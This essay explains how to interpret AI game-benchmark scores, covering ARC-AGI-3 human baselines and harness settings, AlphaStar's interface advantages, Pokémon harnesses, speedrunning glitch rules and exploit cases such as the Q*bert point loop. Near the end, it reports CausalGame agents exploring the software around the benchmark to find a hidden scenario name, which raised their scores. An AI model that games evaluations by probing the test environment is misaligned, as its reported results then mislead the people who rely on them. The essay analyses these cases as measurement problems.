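The change can matter much more to an agent that needs about as many actions as a human. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 14. The score squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that takes 14 gets 51% for the level under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

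### How the test-takers behaved

People also respond to scoring rules, which for the testers meant their pay. Each received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Some rushed through the games with little effort, dropping the harder ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation concluded that these testers had misunderstood the incentive and excluded their sessions.

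They may have understood it well enough. Any tester stuck on a hard game could expect to earn more by moving to the next one. Half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although testers were allowed 20. Some of these testers probably gave up on games they could have solved with more patience.

The exclusion is reasonable if the baseline is meant to show what people can do when they try. But it makes the human group look better than all the participants would, and so does the rule that play counts as an attempt only after more than 30 actions.

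The bonus may also have pushed the baseline in the other direction, making it easier to beat. It rewarded testers for finishing a game regardless of how many moves they took, while the AI systems are scored on their move count. Testers had no financial reason to save moves, so they may have used more than they needed. Some did care about efficiency and restarted a level they had worked out in order to play it better. OpenAI notes that the models are not told how they will be scored.

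In the 2025 public preview, by contrast, over 1,200 people played the games more than 3,900 times, and ARC Prize reports that the persistent ones "speed ran" them, replaying a game until they were close to the fewest possible moves. By then they had nothing left to discover, so their move counts measured how well they could carry out a known solution.

ARC Prize counts only a person's first run. It excluded even the preview's first runs from the official baseline, because visitors could have played anonymously before logging in. A baseline built from repeat runs would have made every AI system look worse, since a newcomer has to spend moves learning the rules.

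Human play data collected for other purposes can make a misleading baseline. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games. The instructions prioritized detailed commentary over quick completion, and the published set contains 144 runs, all successful, averaging about 950 actions each. A baseline built from these runs would not show how often people fail, and might make the players look unusually slow.

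The recordings are more useful for explaining what the extra moves were for. Liu and colleagues found that people and language models both commonly tested specific ideas, but people explored without a specific hypothesis more often than the models did. Such exploration uses up actions, which may partly explain why people need more of them.

### Three true statements about people and ARC-AGI-3

Three published findings about this benchmark seem to contradict one another. People can solve every game. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

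An invented game with one level shows how all three can be true. Ten people try it, and six finish. The baseline is the upper median of those six, which is the fourth-lowest count, 14 actions.

| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 100% |
| 4 (baseline) | 14 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 49% |
| 6 | 28 | 25% |
| 7 to 10 | did not finish | 0% |

People can clearly solve the level, but the ten players average 47.4% because four score zero and the two slowest finishers lose most of their credit. An AI system that finishes in 7 actions uses half as many as the median finisher.

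The published findings also differ in which humans they count. A game is "solvable" if at least two people finished it, even if nobody finished every game. The 48% is an average over testers, including those who got stuck. The 96% comes from comparing Astra with the median person among only those who completed each level.

OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, since it makes its models' scores look better, but the estimate is plausible. For five of the public games, ARC Prize lists how far each of exactly ten players got. Even if all of them had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average scores would have been:

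| Game | Players who finished | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 73.6% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 70.7% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46.2% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 43.6% |

The five games average 66.8%, and slow play would lower that further. The online commenter momom2 estimated from the foundation's graphs, with help from an AI model, that the average person scores between 40% and 80%. These games suggest the upper part of that range is too high.

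With OpenAI's preferred settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games. That is about four-fifths of the average tester's score of 48%, but it looks far below human level to a reader who assumes people score 100%.

momom2 calls the launch comparison, in which people could solve 100% of the games and AI systems scored below 1%, "basically p-hacking", a term for analysing data in whichever way gives the desired result. The complaint is partly right. The 100% counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score averaged over all the games, so the two should not share an axis. A fairer comparison still leaves a wide gap, however. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, against about 48% for the average tester, and the difference is too large to blame on the fact that the models played private games, which are harder than the public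 ones.

Astra's result has the opposite problem, because it understates the model's lead over the average tester. The people who complete a late level tend to be the stronger players, and Astra beat the median of that group on nearly every level, using 51.7% fewer actions on average. The comparison doesn't show that Astra is more efficient than the best people. That would require comparing its action counts with the fewest actions any first-time player took on each level, which the foundation also records.

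Counting moves also leaves out cost. Astra learned from less experience than the typical finisher, but cost roughly 25 times as much per game as a human attempt. ARC Prize calculates that a human attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's run on the 55 semi-private games, at the same settings, cost $17,332, or about $315 per game.

### Questions to ask of any human baseline

The same questions apply to other benchmarks, including ones whose human results look simpler. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, present 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. Their main chart has a dashed line across the top to show that humans beat every game, and the best single model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. Six questions help to interpret that line:

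- **Who were the people?** They came through personal and professional networks, academics, nominations by professors, and puzzle-solving communities. They were probably better at puzzles than the public who played ARC-AGI-3.
- **How much had they practised, compared with the AI system?** Battleday and colleagues count only a person's first attempt at a game, and most of the games are private, so neither side should have seen them before.
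- **What did their instructions and rewards encourage?** The organisers told people to take their time, and some played for over an hour. The benchmark doesn't penalise extra moves within its limits, so a careful player loses nothing by experimenting.
- **Which results are missing?** On levels that both sides beat, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, and the step counts leave out every level where it failed.
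- **Does the human figure describe one person, an average or a group's best results?** The dashed line combines the successes of many people, since each game needed just one winner. The matching AI figure combines the successes of all the models in the basic harness, and it is 57 games, not 50.
- **Did both sides have the same time, tools and budget?** People were encouraged to use pen and paper. Most model runs had a limit of $200 or 12 hours per game, and a model that reached its limit was counted as having lost.

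## Check what stands between the player and the game

A game score depends on both the player and the interface that connects the player to the game. A person looks at a screen and works a keyboard or controller by hand. A program may instead receive a list of every object on the map and send commands that never miss their target. Changing the interface can change a score as much as changing the player can, so interpreting a score requires knowing what the player could see, do and remember.

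### AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map

In January 2019, DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players gather resources and build armies. AlphaStar had won all ten of its recorded matches against two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa").

By DeepMind's count, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, MaNa about 390 and TLO nearly 680. AlphaStar took about a third of a second, on average, to respond to what it observed. DeepMind took these figures as a sign that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

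The averages are weak evidence for that. Professionals make many clicks that change nothing, such as giving the same order twice. AlphaStar wasted few clicks and placed them all exactly. Its rate also rose far above its average in battles, when fast control of individual soldiers matters most. A hypothetical player who makes 100 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,500 in the tenth averages only 240, which is below MaNa's figure, even though nobody could make 1,500 useful actions in a minute by hand.

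AlphaStar also had a wider view than a human player, who sees a small part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see or command anything elsewhere. AlphaStar received the details of every visible unit on the whole map at once, though the game still hid enemy units that none of its own could see. DeepMind noted that the program switched between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals, but it never had to lose sight of one battle to attend to another.

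DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera as people do, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game. A single game is not enough to show that the wide view explained the earlier wins. The new version had also trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five matches against related versions. In DeepMind's internal ratings, a camera-limited version was almost as strong as one with the full view.

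*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a better test, in which a later version of AlphaStar used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played on the game's public servers and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. This result supports the claim that AlphaStar outplays nearly everyone under roughly human limits. The January matches support only the narrower claim that it could beat two professionals when it had a wider view and could act in faster bursts than they could. The later limits still left it some advantage, because it could take all 22 actions within one second and a program doesn't misclick.

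### What a fair comparison would have to match

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list six ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unequal. AlphaStar's matches were unequal in most of them:

| Dimension | What to ask | AlphaStar in January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Do both sides receive the same information in the same form? | It read unit data from the whole map, while people saw one screen at a time |
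| Movement | Can both act equally fast and precisely? | It could act in very fast bursts with perfect aim |
| History | Have both practised for the same time? | Each version had up to 200 years' worth of play |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same facts about the game? | It began by learning from recorded human games |
| Computing | Do both have the same processing power? | It trained on specialised chips |
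| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the rest of the world? | People could draw on experience outside StarCraft, and it couldn't |

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial player that is practically a human being. Since testers can't remove every difference between artificial and human players, they have to decide which differences could produce the result without the ability being tested. Fast, exact clicking can win a StarCraft battle for a player with a mediocre plan, so it matters a great deal when the test is meant to measure strategy. It hardly matters in a puzzle game that waits for each move.

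When the player is a language model, memory also differs, because the model retains no information between requests unless the harness sends it back.

### Language models playing Pokémon

The Pokémon games show how much a harness can supply to a model. The player walks through towns and caves, collects creatures and fights turn-based battles with them, so quick reflexes don't matter. A full game takes a person a few dozen hours, and a model can easily get lost or forget what it was doing.

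In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude playing Pokémon Red. The harness gave Claude screenshots and some facts read from the game's memory. Claude could also keep a file of notes and use a navigation tool that walked the character to a chosen spot on the screen. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a different harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished Pokémon Blue that May. Zhang's harness kept a text map of the places Gemini had explored and marked the walkable squares. Gemini could also call separate copies of the model, with their own instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

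The text map matters because these models often misread the screen, for example by mistaking a wall for a path. With the map, the model doesn't have to find the walls in a picture. A viewer who saw Gemini finish while Claude was stuck in a cave couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the models. For this reason, Zhang warned viewers not to treat the two runs as a benchmark.

Finishing times can also depend on the harness. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 gives 813 hours for the first completed run, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and about 406 hours for a second run with the finalized harness. The harness may account for much of the difference. Counting moves instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. If a character has to walk 12 squares, a model that presses buttons takes 12 steps, while a model with a navigation tool may take one.

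Claude also tried to get out of the cave, Mt. Moon, by losing on purpose. When all of a player's creatures faint, the game returns the player to the last Pokémon Center they visited, where the creatures recover. Claude expected to wake up in the town beyond the cave, but the game sent it back to where it had come from.

Deliberate fainting breaks no rule, and speedrunners use it as a shortcut, which they call a death warp. It is good evidence that a player understands the game if the player knows where it leads, but Claude's use of it was evidence of a wrong belief about the game. A model with a good map would have had less reason to try it. A log that recorded only the character's location would not distinguish Claude's mistake from a speedrunner's shortcut.

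Later runs removed much of this help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a vision-only harness, in which the model works from the screen image. This is much better evidence that a model can read the screen, but it doesn't show how much the harness helped with memory, because a harness can restrict what the model sees and still preserve everything it has thought. The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI investigated why.

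### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness threw away

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness was deliberately plain, with no tools or special features. OpenAI found two settings in it that made learning difficult.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Sol might work out that one key turns a bucket and another pours paint, and plan to turn the bucket twice before pouring. Unless it put that plan in the notes, the plan would be gone after the first turn and Sol would have to work out the game again.

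The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. Many games take hundreds of moves, so a player that learned a rule on the first level could lose the evidence for it before the rule became important.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

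Both runs used the same model, so the experiment is strong evidence that the harness had held it back. The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published only a score for the two combined.

The result also casts doubt on the earlier diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It examined 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and attributed their failures to the way they reasoned. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but kept returning to the idea that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after each move might well behave like this.

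The harness is a less convincing explanation for some of the other failures. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions with a wrong assumption about what clicking did, then kept using that assumption on the second level, where it no longer worked. Better memory alone wouldn't necessarily fix that. Without running these two models again in a different harness, we can't tell how much of their low scores is due to the models themselves.

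### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. These scores come from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models:

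| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting made a difference of 45 points with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

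The bottom row also suggests that saved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. A model that does little or no private reasoning has little to save, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. Keeping a usable history of the game may account for much of that increase. Oddly, Astra did better with no effort than with low effort in the Standard harness, possibly because, without private reasoning, it put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

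At maximum effort, the adapter run cost about a third less than the Standard run. In the 167 cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.66 times faster. These token and speed results cover only games that Astra could solve even with the plainer harness. There were 480 possible cases, if every public and semi-private game counts once at each effort level.

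### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong together

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as saturating ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, and Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published the article, did too. Astra was tested with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness changed between the two scores.

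The Standard scores allow a cleaner comparison, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Astra is clearly the better player, by 54.9 points. Switching Astra to the adapter adds another 37.2 points:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2 = 92.1

The number of points the harness adds can depend on the model, so it won't always be 37.2. Suppose Sol would have scored 25% on the same games with an adapter. Adding the harness to Sol would then raise the score by 17.2 points, and switching to the better model would raise it by another 74.9. The total gain is the same, but the shares differ because the adapter helps one model more than the other.

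Sol's 38.3% can't fill the gap, because it comes from the public games, which are easier. A similar problem affects OpenAI's claim that this score put Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Opus score is official, but Opus was run only at high effort because there was little time for testing. The two models were therefore tested with different harnesses, effort settings and sets of games.

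A rough correction shows how much the set of games could matter. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score (7.8 / 13.3). If the same proportion held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5. The proportion may well change with the harness, so we can't tell from the published scores which model was better.

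### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Every model gets the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game, and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also believes a future system with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

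OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. Removing that reasoning tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. The comparison with human testers supports this argument, since they could remember their thinking from earlier moves.

Both arguments have weaknesses. An identical interface can still favour one company's models if it happens to suit how that company trained them. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's interface. If so, the harness was less equal than it looked. But if each company uses its own adapter, a lead may come from better software for managing memory, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from the model itself.

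François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, drew the line at whether a feature was made for the test. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, even though they create "a potential parity issue" between companies, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. Chollet rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. (With a harness built for ARC-AGI-3, Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report, but that raises the separate question of tailoring.)

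ARC Prize decided to report scores from both harnesses and label each one. This is the better policy because the two scores measure different things, and the gap between them is also informative.

### The results at the end of 2026

By December, several companies had models near the top of the scale. The table combines the scores that Faisal reports from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of official scores up to 20 November, and the earlier scores for GPT-6 Astra:

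| Model | Company | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The models' ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness but comes third with the adapters. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models, while the Standard scores span more than 31 points. The Standard harness is therefore more useful for ranking, as long as the reader remembers that its scores partly reflect how well a model can manage with only its own notes.

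ARC Prize's list of official scores has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness used for each score. Fable 5.2's 97.72% must be an adapter result, as the table above classifies it, because its Standard score is much lower. GPT-5.6's 7.78%, in the same column, is a Standard result. Anyone who uses the column to measure progress since July will repeat the mistake in the news reports. The list also gives 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, which suggests an adapter but doesn't prove one.

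### Which claim each score supports

Each of the main scores is good evidence for something, as long as the claim includes the conditions:

| Score | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, 7.8%, Standard | Sol played unfamiliar games poorly when it lost its reasoning after each move | Sol could hardly learn unfamiliar games at all |
| Sol, 13.3% to 38.3%, public games | The two settings together nearly tripled the score of the same model | Sol was better than Opus 5 |
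| Astra, 62.7%, Standard | Astra was far better than Sol in the same minimal harness | Astra's limit on these games was about 63% |
| Astra, 99.9%, Provider Adapter | Astra, with its company's memory features, could learn nearly all these games at least as efficiently as the human baseline | Astra improved on Sol by 92 points through better reasoning alone |

Tools further narrow the claim that a score can support. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad. The joint performance is the relevant figure for someone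 who plans to use Astra with those tools, but not for a comparison with the human testers.

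## Look for glitches and decide whether they count

A player with an ordinary controller and no extra tools can still get a score because of a glitch in the game. Earning that score may take great skill, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure. Speedrunners have had to decide which glitches to allow, and their methods are useful to anyone who has to make the same decision about an AI system.

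### The Super Mario World credits warp

In Super Mario World, a platform game for the Super Nintendo, players normally work through the levels and defeat the villain, Bowser, before the closing credits appear. A trick called the *credits warp* lets a player start the credits during the first level.

The trick works because the console stores everything as numbers, and the same number can be data or an instruction. The number 32, for example, can be an object's horizontal position or an instruction to jump to another part of the program. A player who gets the processor to read object positions as instructions can write a short program by putting objects in the right places. Speedrunners call this *arbitrary code execution*.

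Bramus (2015), in *Super Mario World “Credits Warp”*, quotes an explanation of the human version. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, explain in more detail how the crash begins in a later version. Together they give these steps:

1. **Place the shells.** The player leaves turtle shells at exact positions, which the game stores as numbers.
2. **Prepare the crash.** The player makes other objects appear and disappear in a set order and at exact heights. This determines which numbers the processor will read when the game goes wrong.
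3. **Take Yoshi's coin.** Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, starts to eat a coin, but Mario grabs it first. The game still registers something on Yoshi's tongue, although nothing is there.
4. **Substitute an enemy.** A Charging Chuck, which Yoshi normally can't eat, appears at that moment and takes the coin's place.
5. **Run the positions as a program.** The game has no proper instructions for what happens when Yoshi eats a Chuck, so the processor jumps to a place that contains no program. This usually crashes the game. After the preparation, the processor reads the shells' positions as instructions, and these start the credits.

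Masterjun discovered that eating the Chuck could lead to the credits. Masterjun makes *tool-assisted* runs, in which a player slows the game down and chooses the button presses frame by frame. The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes* reports that Jeffw356 was the first to do the trick by hand, in 4:59 on an emulator (software that imitates a console). SethBling then did it on a real Super Nintendo, which showed that the trick did not depend on the emulator, and a day later cut the record to 4:49. Kotaku Australia reports that SethBling later finished in under 55 seconds using a new variation with four controllers plugged in. The tool-assisted version by Doomsday31415 and colleagues takes 41.68 seconds.

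SethBling's runs are strong evidence of precise control and long practice. They give almost no evidence that SethBling could get through the later levels, because the runs skip them. They are also weak evidence that SethBling can discover glitches, since someone else found this one.

### Categories, published rules and moderators

Speedrunners usually rank runs that use a powerful glitch separately instead of banning the glitch. In an *any%* run, players may reach the ending by almost any route. A *100%* run typically requires them to collect everything, and a *glitchless* run bans certain glitches. Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?* explains that runners add categories when the unrestricted version is uninteresting.

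*Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) describes two speedrunning glitches. In Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, a glitch that skips to the credits cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, another glitch cut it from 46 minutes to 21. Runners kept the faster times and opened new categories that ban the glitches for people who enjoyed the older routes.

The rules can be very specific. yoshi.science, a community site for the game Yoshi's Island, stops the clock in another category when Bowser explodes, but credits warp runs never reach Bowser, so their clock stops when the screen has faded to black. TASVideos, an archive of tool-assisted runs, allows arbitrary code execution in its standard categories only for any%. It also has a Super Mario World run with unusual rules that let the player corrupt the game's memory but execute code only to escape a crash,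 not to jump to the credits.

The records for an earlier game, Super Mario Bros., show why it helps to rank these runs separately. The designers hid *warp zones* in the game that let players skip levels. As of November 2026, the same runner held all three records:

| Category | Glitches | Warp zones | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any% | Allowed | Allowed | 4:54.299 |
| Glitchless | Banned | Allowed | 5:02.685 |
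| Warpless | Allowed | Banned | 18:49.972 |

The glitches save about 8 seconds, while the warp zones, which the designers included as shortcuts, save almost 14 minutes. Whether the designers intended a shortcut is a poor guide to how much of the game it skips. A tester who wants to know whether someone can play all 32 levels would need to ban the warp zones, even though they are not glitches.

Volunteer moderators rule on new tricks. On one game's leaderboard, they decided that glitchless runners could no longer use a timer or metronome to control supposedly random events against the strongest opponents. They opened a new category for the technique and asked players to help find older runs that should be moved there.

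Moderators can also have trouble settling on a rule. From October 2025, Super Mario Bros. runners could switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. Early in 2026, the moderators voted to ban this after consulting two leading players who used the technique and were competing for the record. They reversed the ban in July after more feedback from the community.

### What "glitchless" means

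A game's code can't determine what counts as a glitch. Scully-Blaker explains why in *A Practiced Practice* by separating a game's implicit rules from its explicit ones. Implicit rules are what players assume about the game's world, for example that a closed door is solid. Explicit rules are what the software permits. In Ocarina of Time, a well-timed sideways hop lets the character pass through one particular door and skip the first three dungeons. This breaks an implicit rule but no explicit one, since the software allows it.

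Hemmingsen compares game code to the laws of physics. The high jumper Dick Fosbury invented a technique that physics had always allowed but other jumpers hadn't considered. Similarly, a speedrunner who passes through a wall has found something that was always possible in the game. People still have to decide whether it should count, because the code only determines what players can do.

Runners' bans do not follow from the code either. In Grand Theft Auto IV, players can restore their health by entering a secret number on the character's phone. The programmers put this in deliberately, but speedrunners ban it. Ocarina runners are allowed to use a glitch that makes the character effectively invincible. Hemmingsen argues that this is because speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions, which a built-in cheat code doesn't do. On this view, a "glitchless" run excludes only certain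 glitches, usually to preserve challenges that runners enjoy.

In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand argues for a less arbitrary standard. The glitchless rules for Ocarina describe glitches as hard to define and rely on a list of techniques that the community voted on. Ricksand objects that the same run could set a record or be disqualified depending on its date, and proposes allowing a technique if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. For example, explosions push people in that world, so a player may jump while holding a live bomb and let the blast carry the character further.

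This standard is clearer than a vote, but someone still has to interpret the fiction. Ocarina has magic, and one of its dungeons is full of solid-looking walls that the player must walk through. Ricksand accepts that fans might explain a glitch as magic, and that the standard can't be used for abstract games. It therefore wouldn't help with the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3.

Whichever standard people use, they have to decide whether a technique is legitimate or a glitch. Speedrunners choose their rules partly for enjoyment, while benchmark makers can ask whether a technique still requires the ability they want to measure.

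### Q*bert and the million-point bug

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. The level ends when every cube has the right colour. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy* to train programs to play the game. This method dates from the 1970s and relies on random variation and selection.

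In each round, the researchers made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network and had each play the game once. They then combined the changes from the 50 best copies, giving the most weight to the top scorers, and started the next round from the result. Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours. They trained three networks for each game and tested each by having it play 30 times.

In one solution, the network waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the pyramid instead of completing the level. The enemy followed. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the network could keep repeating the trick.

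*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, instead attributes the loop to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. That would make the loop a glitch, and a ban on glitches would cover it. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the software worked properly and the network exploited the scoring, as the boat did in CoastRunners, so a ban on glitches alone would not cover the loop. Under either explanation, the loop is poor evidence that the network can complete levels.

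Another solution was certainly a glitch. The network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, the game did not advance, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. The same network scored low in 22 of the 30 test runs because, from a slightly different start, it did not trigger the bug.

The three networks had these results on Q\*bert:

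| Network | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| 2 | 16,673 | 6 |
| 3 | 5,137 | 4,094 |

Network 1 must be the one with the million-point bug, and its average describes none of its games well. The average and the very large spread are consistent with eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 of about 6,000:

(8 × 970,000 + 22 × 6,000) / 30 ≈ 263,000

By these estimates, network 1 scored far less than network 2 when it didn't trigger the bug. A reader who saw only the average scores would think network 1 was almost 16 times better.

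### Hide-and-seek and Montezuma's Revenge

Deciding whether a glitch should count is harder when finding it is close to what the researchers wanted to study. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of AI agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders in turn learned to lock the ramps away.

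After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

The experiment tested whether competition leads agents to find new uses for tools. Box surfing is good evidence that it does, since the seekers found a new use for a box after the hiders had blocked the old route, but it is poor evidence that the agents could handle real boxes, because nobody can ride a real box this way.

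Go-Explore, a program that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, first searches for high-scoring sequences of moves and then trains a network to reproduce them reliably. In Montezuma's Revenge, each level ends in a treasure room, where the player normally has a short time to collect gems before moving on. A bug let the program stay in the room and keep collecting points. Its designers removed the sequences that used the bug before training the network, so that the network would learn to get through the levels instead of staying in one room.

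### Emulator faults

Some faults change scores even when the player has no strategy for exploiting them. Toromanoff and colleagues found by chance that games of BattleZone could run for more than 20 hours without ending, and that the same thing happens less often in Yar's Revenge. A single endless game can spoil a program's whole training. The researchers attribute the problem to the emulator and think other games probably have it too.

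When a game's score counter rolls over to zero, the change in score can be negative even though the player earned points. Suppose a six-digit counter stands at 999,900 when the player earns 200 points. It now shows 100. A program that learns from changes in the score receives 100 − 999,900 = −999,800 points instead of 200, so it learns to avoid a good move.

Emulators can also allow tricks that don't work on a real console. Doomsday31415 and colleagues found faster ways to finish the credits warp, but these worked only on the emulator, so they used a slightly slower one that also worked on a Super Nintendo. Hemmingsen notes that competitive speedrunners usually have to play on the original system. AI training needs an emulator's speed, but researchers could check a surprisingly high score by replaying the moves on a console.

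### Agents that examine the software around a game

An agent that can run its own programs may find a weakness outside the game. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a benchmark that tests whether language models can work out causes. The agent designs drones for dangerous missions, tests them in small batches, and submits a final design. Its score is the percentage of 1,000 drones with that design that survive.

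The data are misleading because the agent sees only the drones that came back. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find a drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Many of the survivors therefore have broken antennas, which makes strengthening the antenna look sensible. The agent is supposed to discover the antenna's real effect by experiment.

Some agents explored the software that ran the game and found the scenario's hidden name, which could give away the trap. Across the 13 affected models, agents repeated the name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. Chen and colleagues removed the leak, compared the results, and found that access to the name had raised survival in the affected trials by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

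Designs by one model, GLM-5.1, survived 94% of the time with the leak and 66% without it. The 94% figure alone should have raised suspicion, because Chen and colleagues calculate that even the best designs survive only 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the scenario. Knowing a scenario's name shouldn't let a model beat that optimum, so the name alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Speedrunners have a similar rule about information from outside the game. Hemmingsen reports that they ban *RAM-watch*, which reads the console's memory during a run, even though it changes nothing in the game. But they allow players to influence random events through the game itself. A benchmark can likewise accept unexpected moves within the game and exclude information from the software around it.

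### Whether finding a glitch shows ability

There is a good argument for letting glitches count. To use one deliberately, a player has to notice something odd, work out what causes it, and learn to repeat it. These are much the same abilities ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. A newcomer to a game without instructions also can't know which rules the designers intended, so it seems unfair to penalise them for using one that works.

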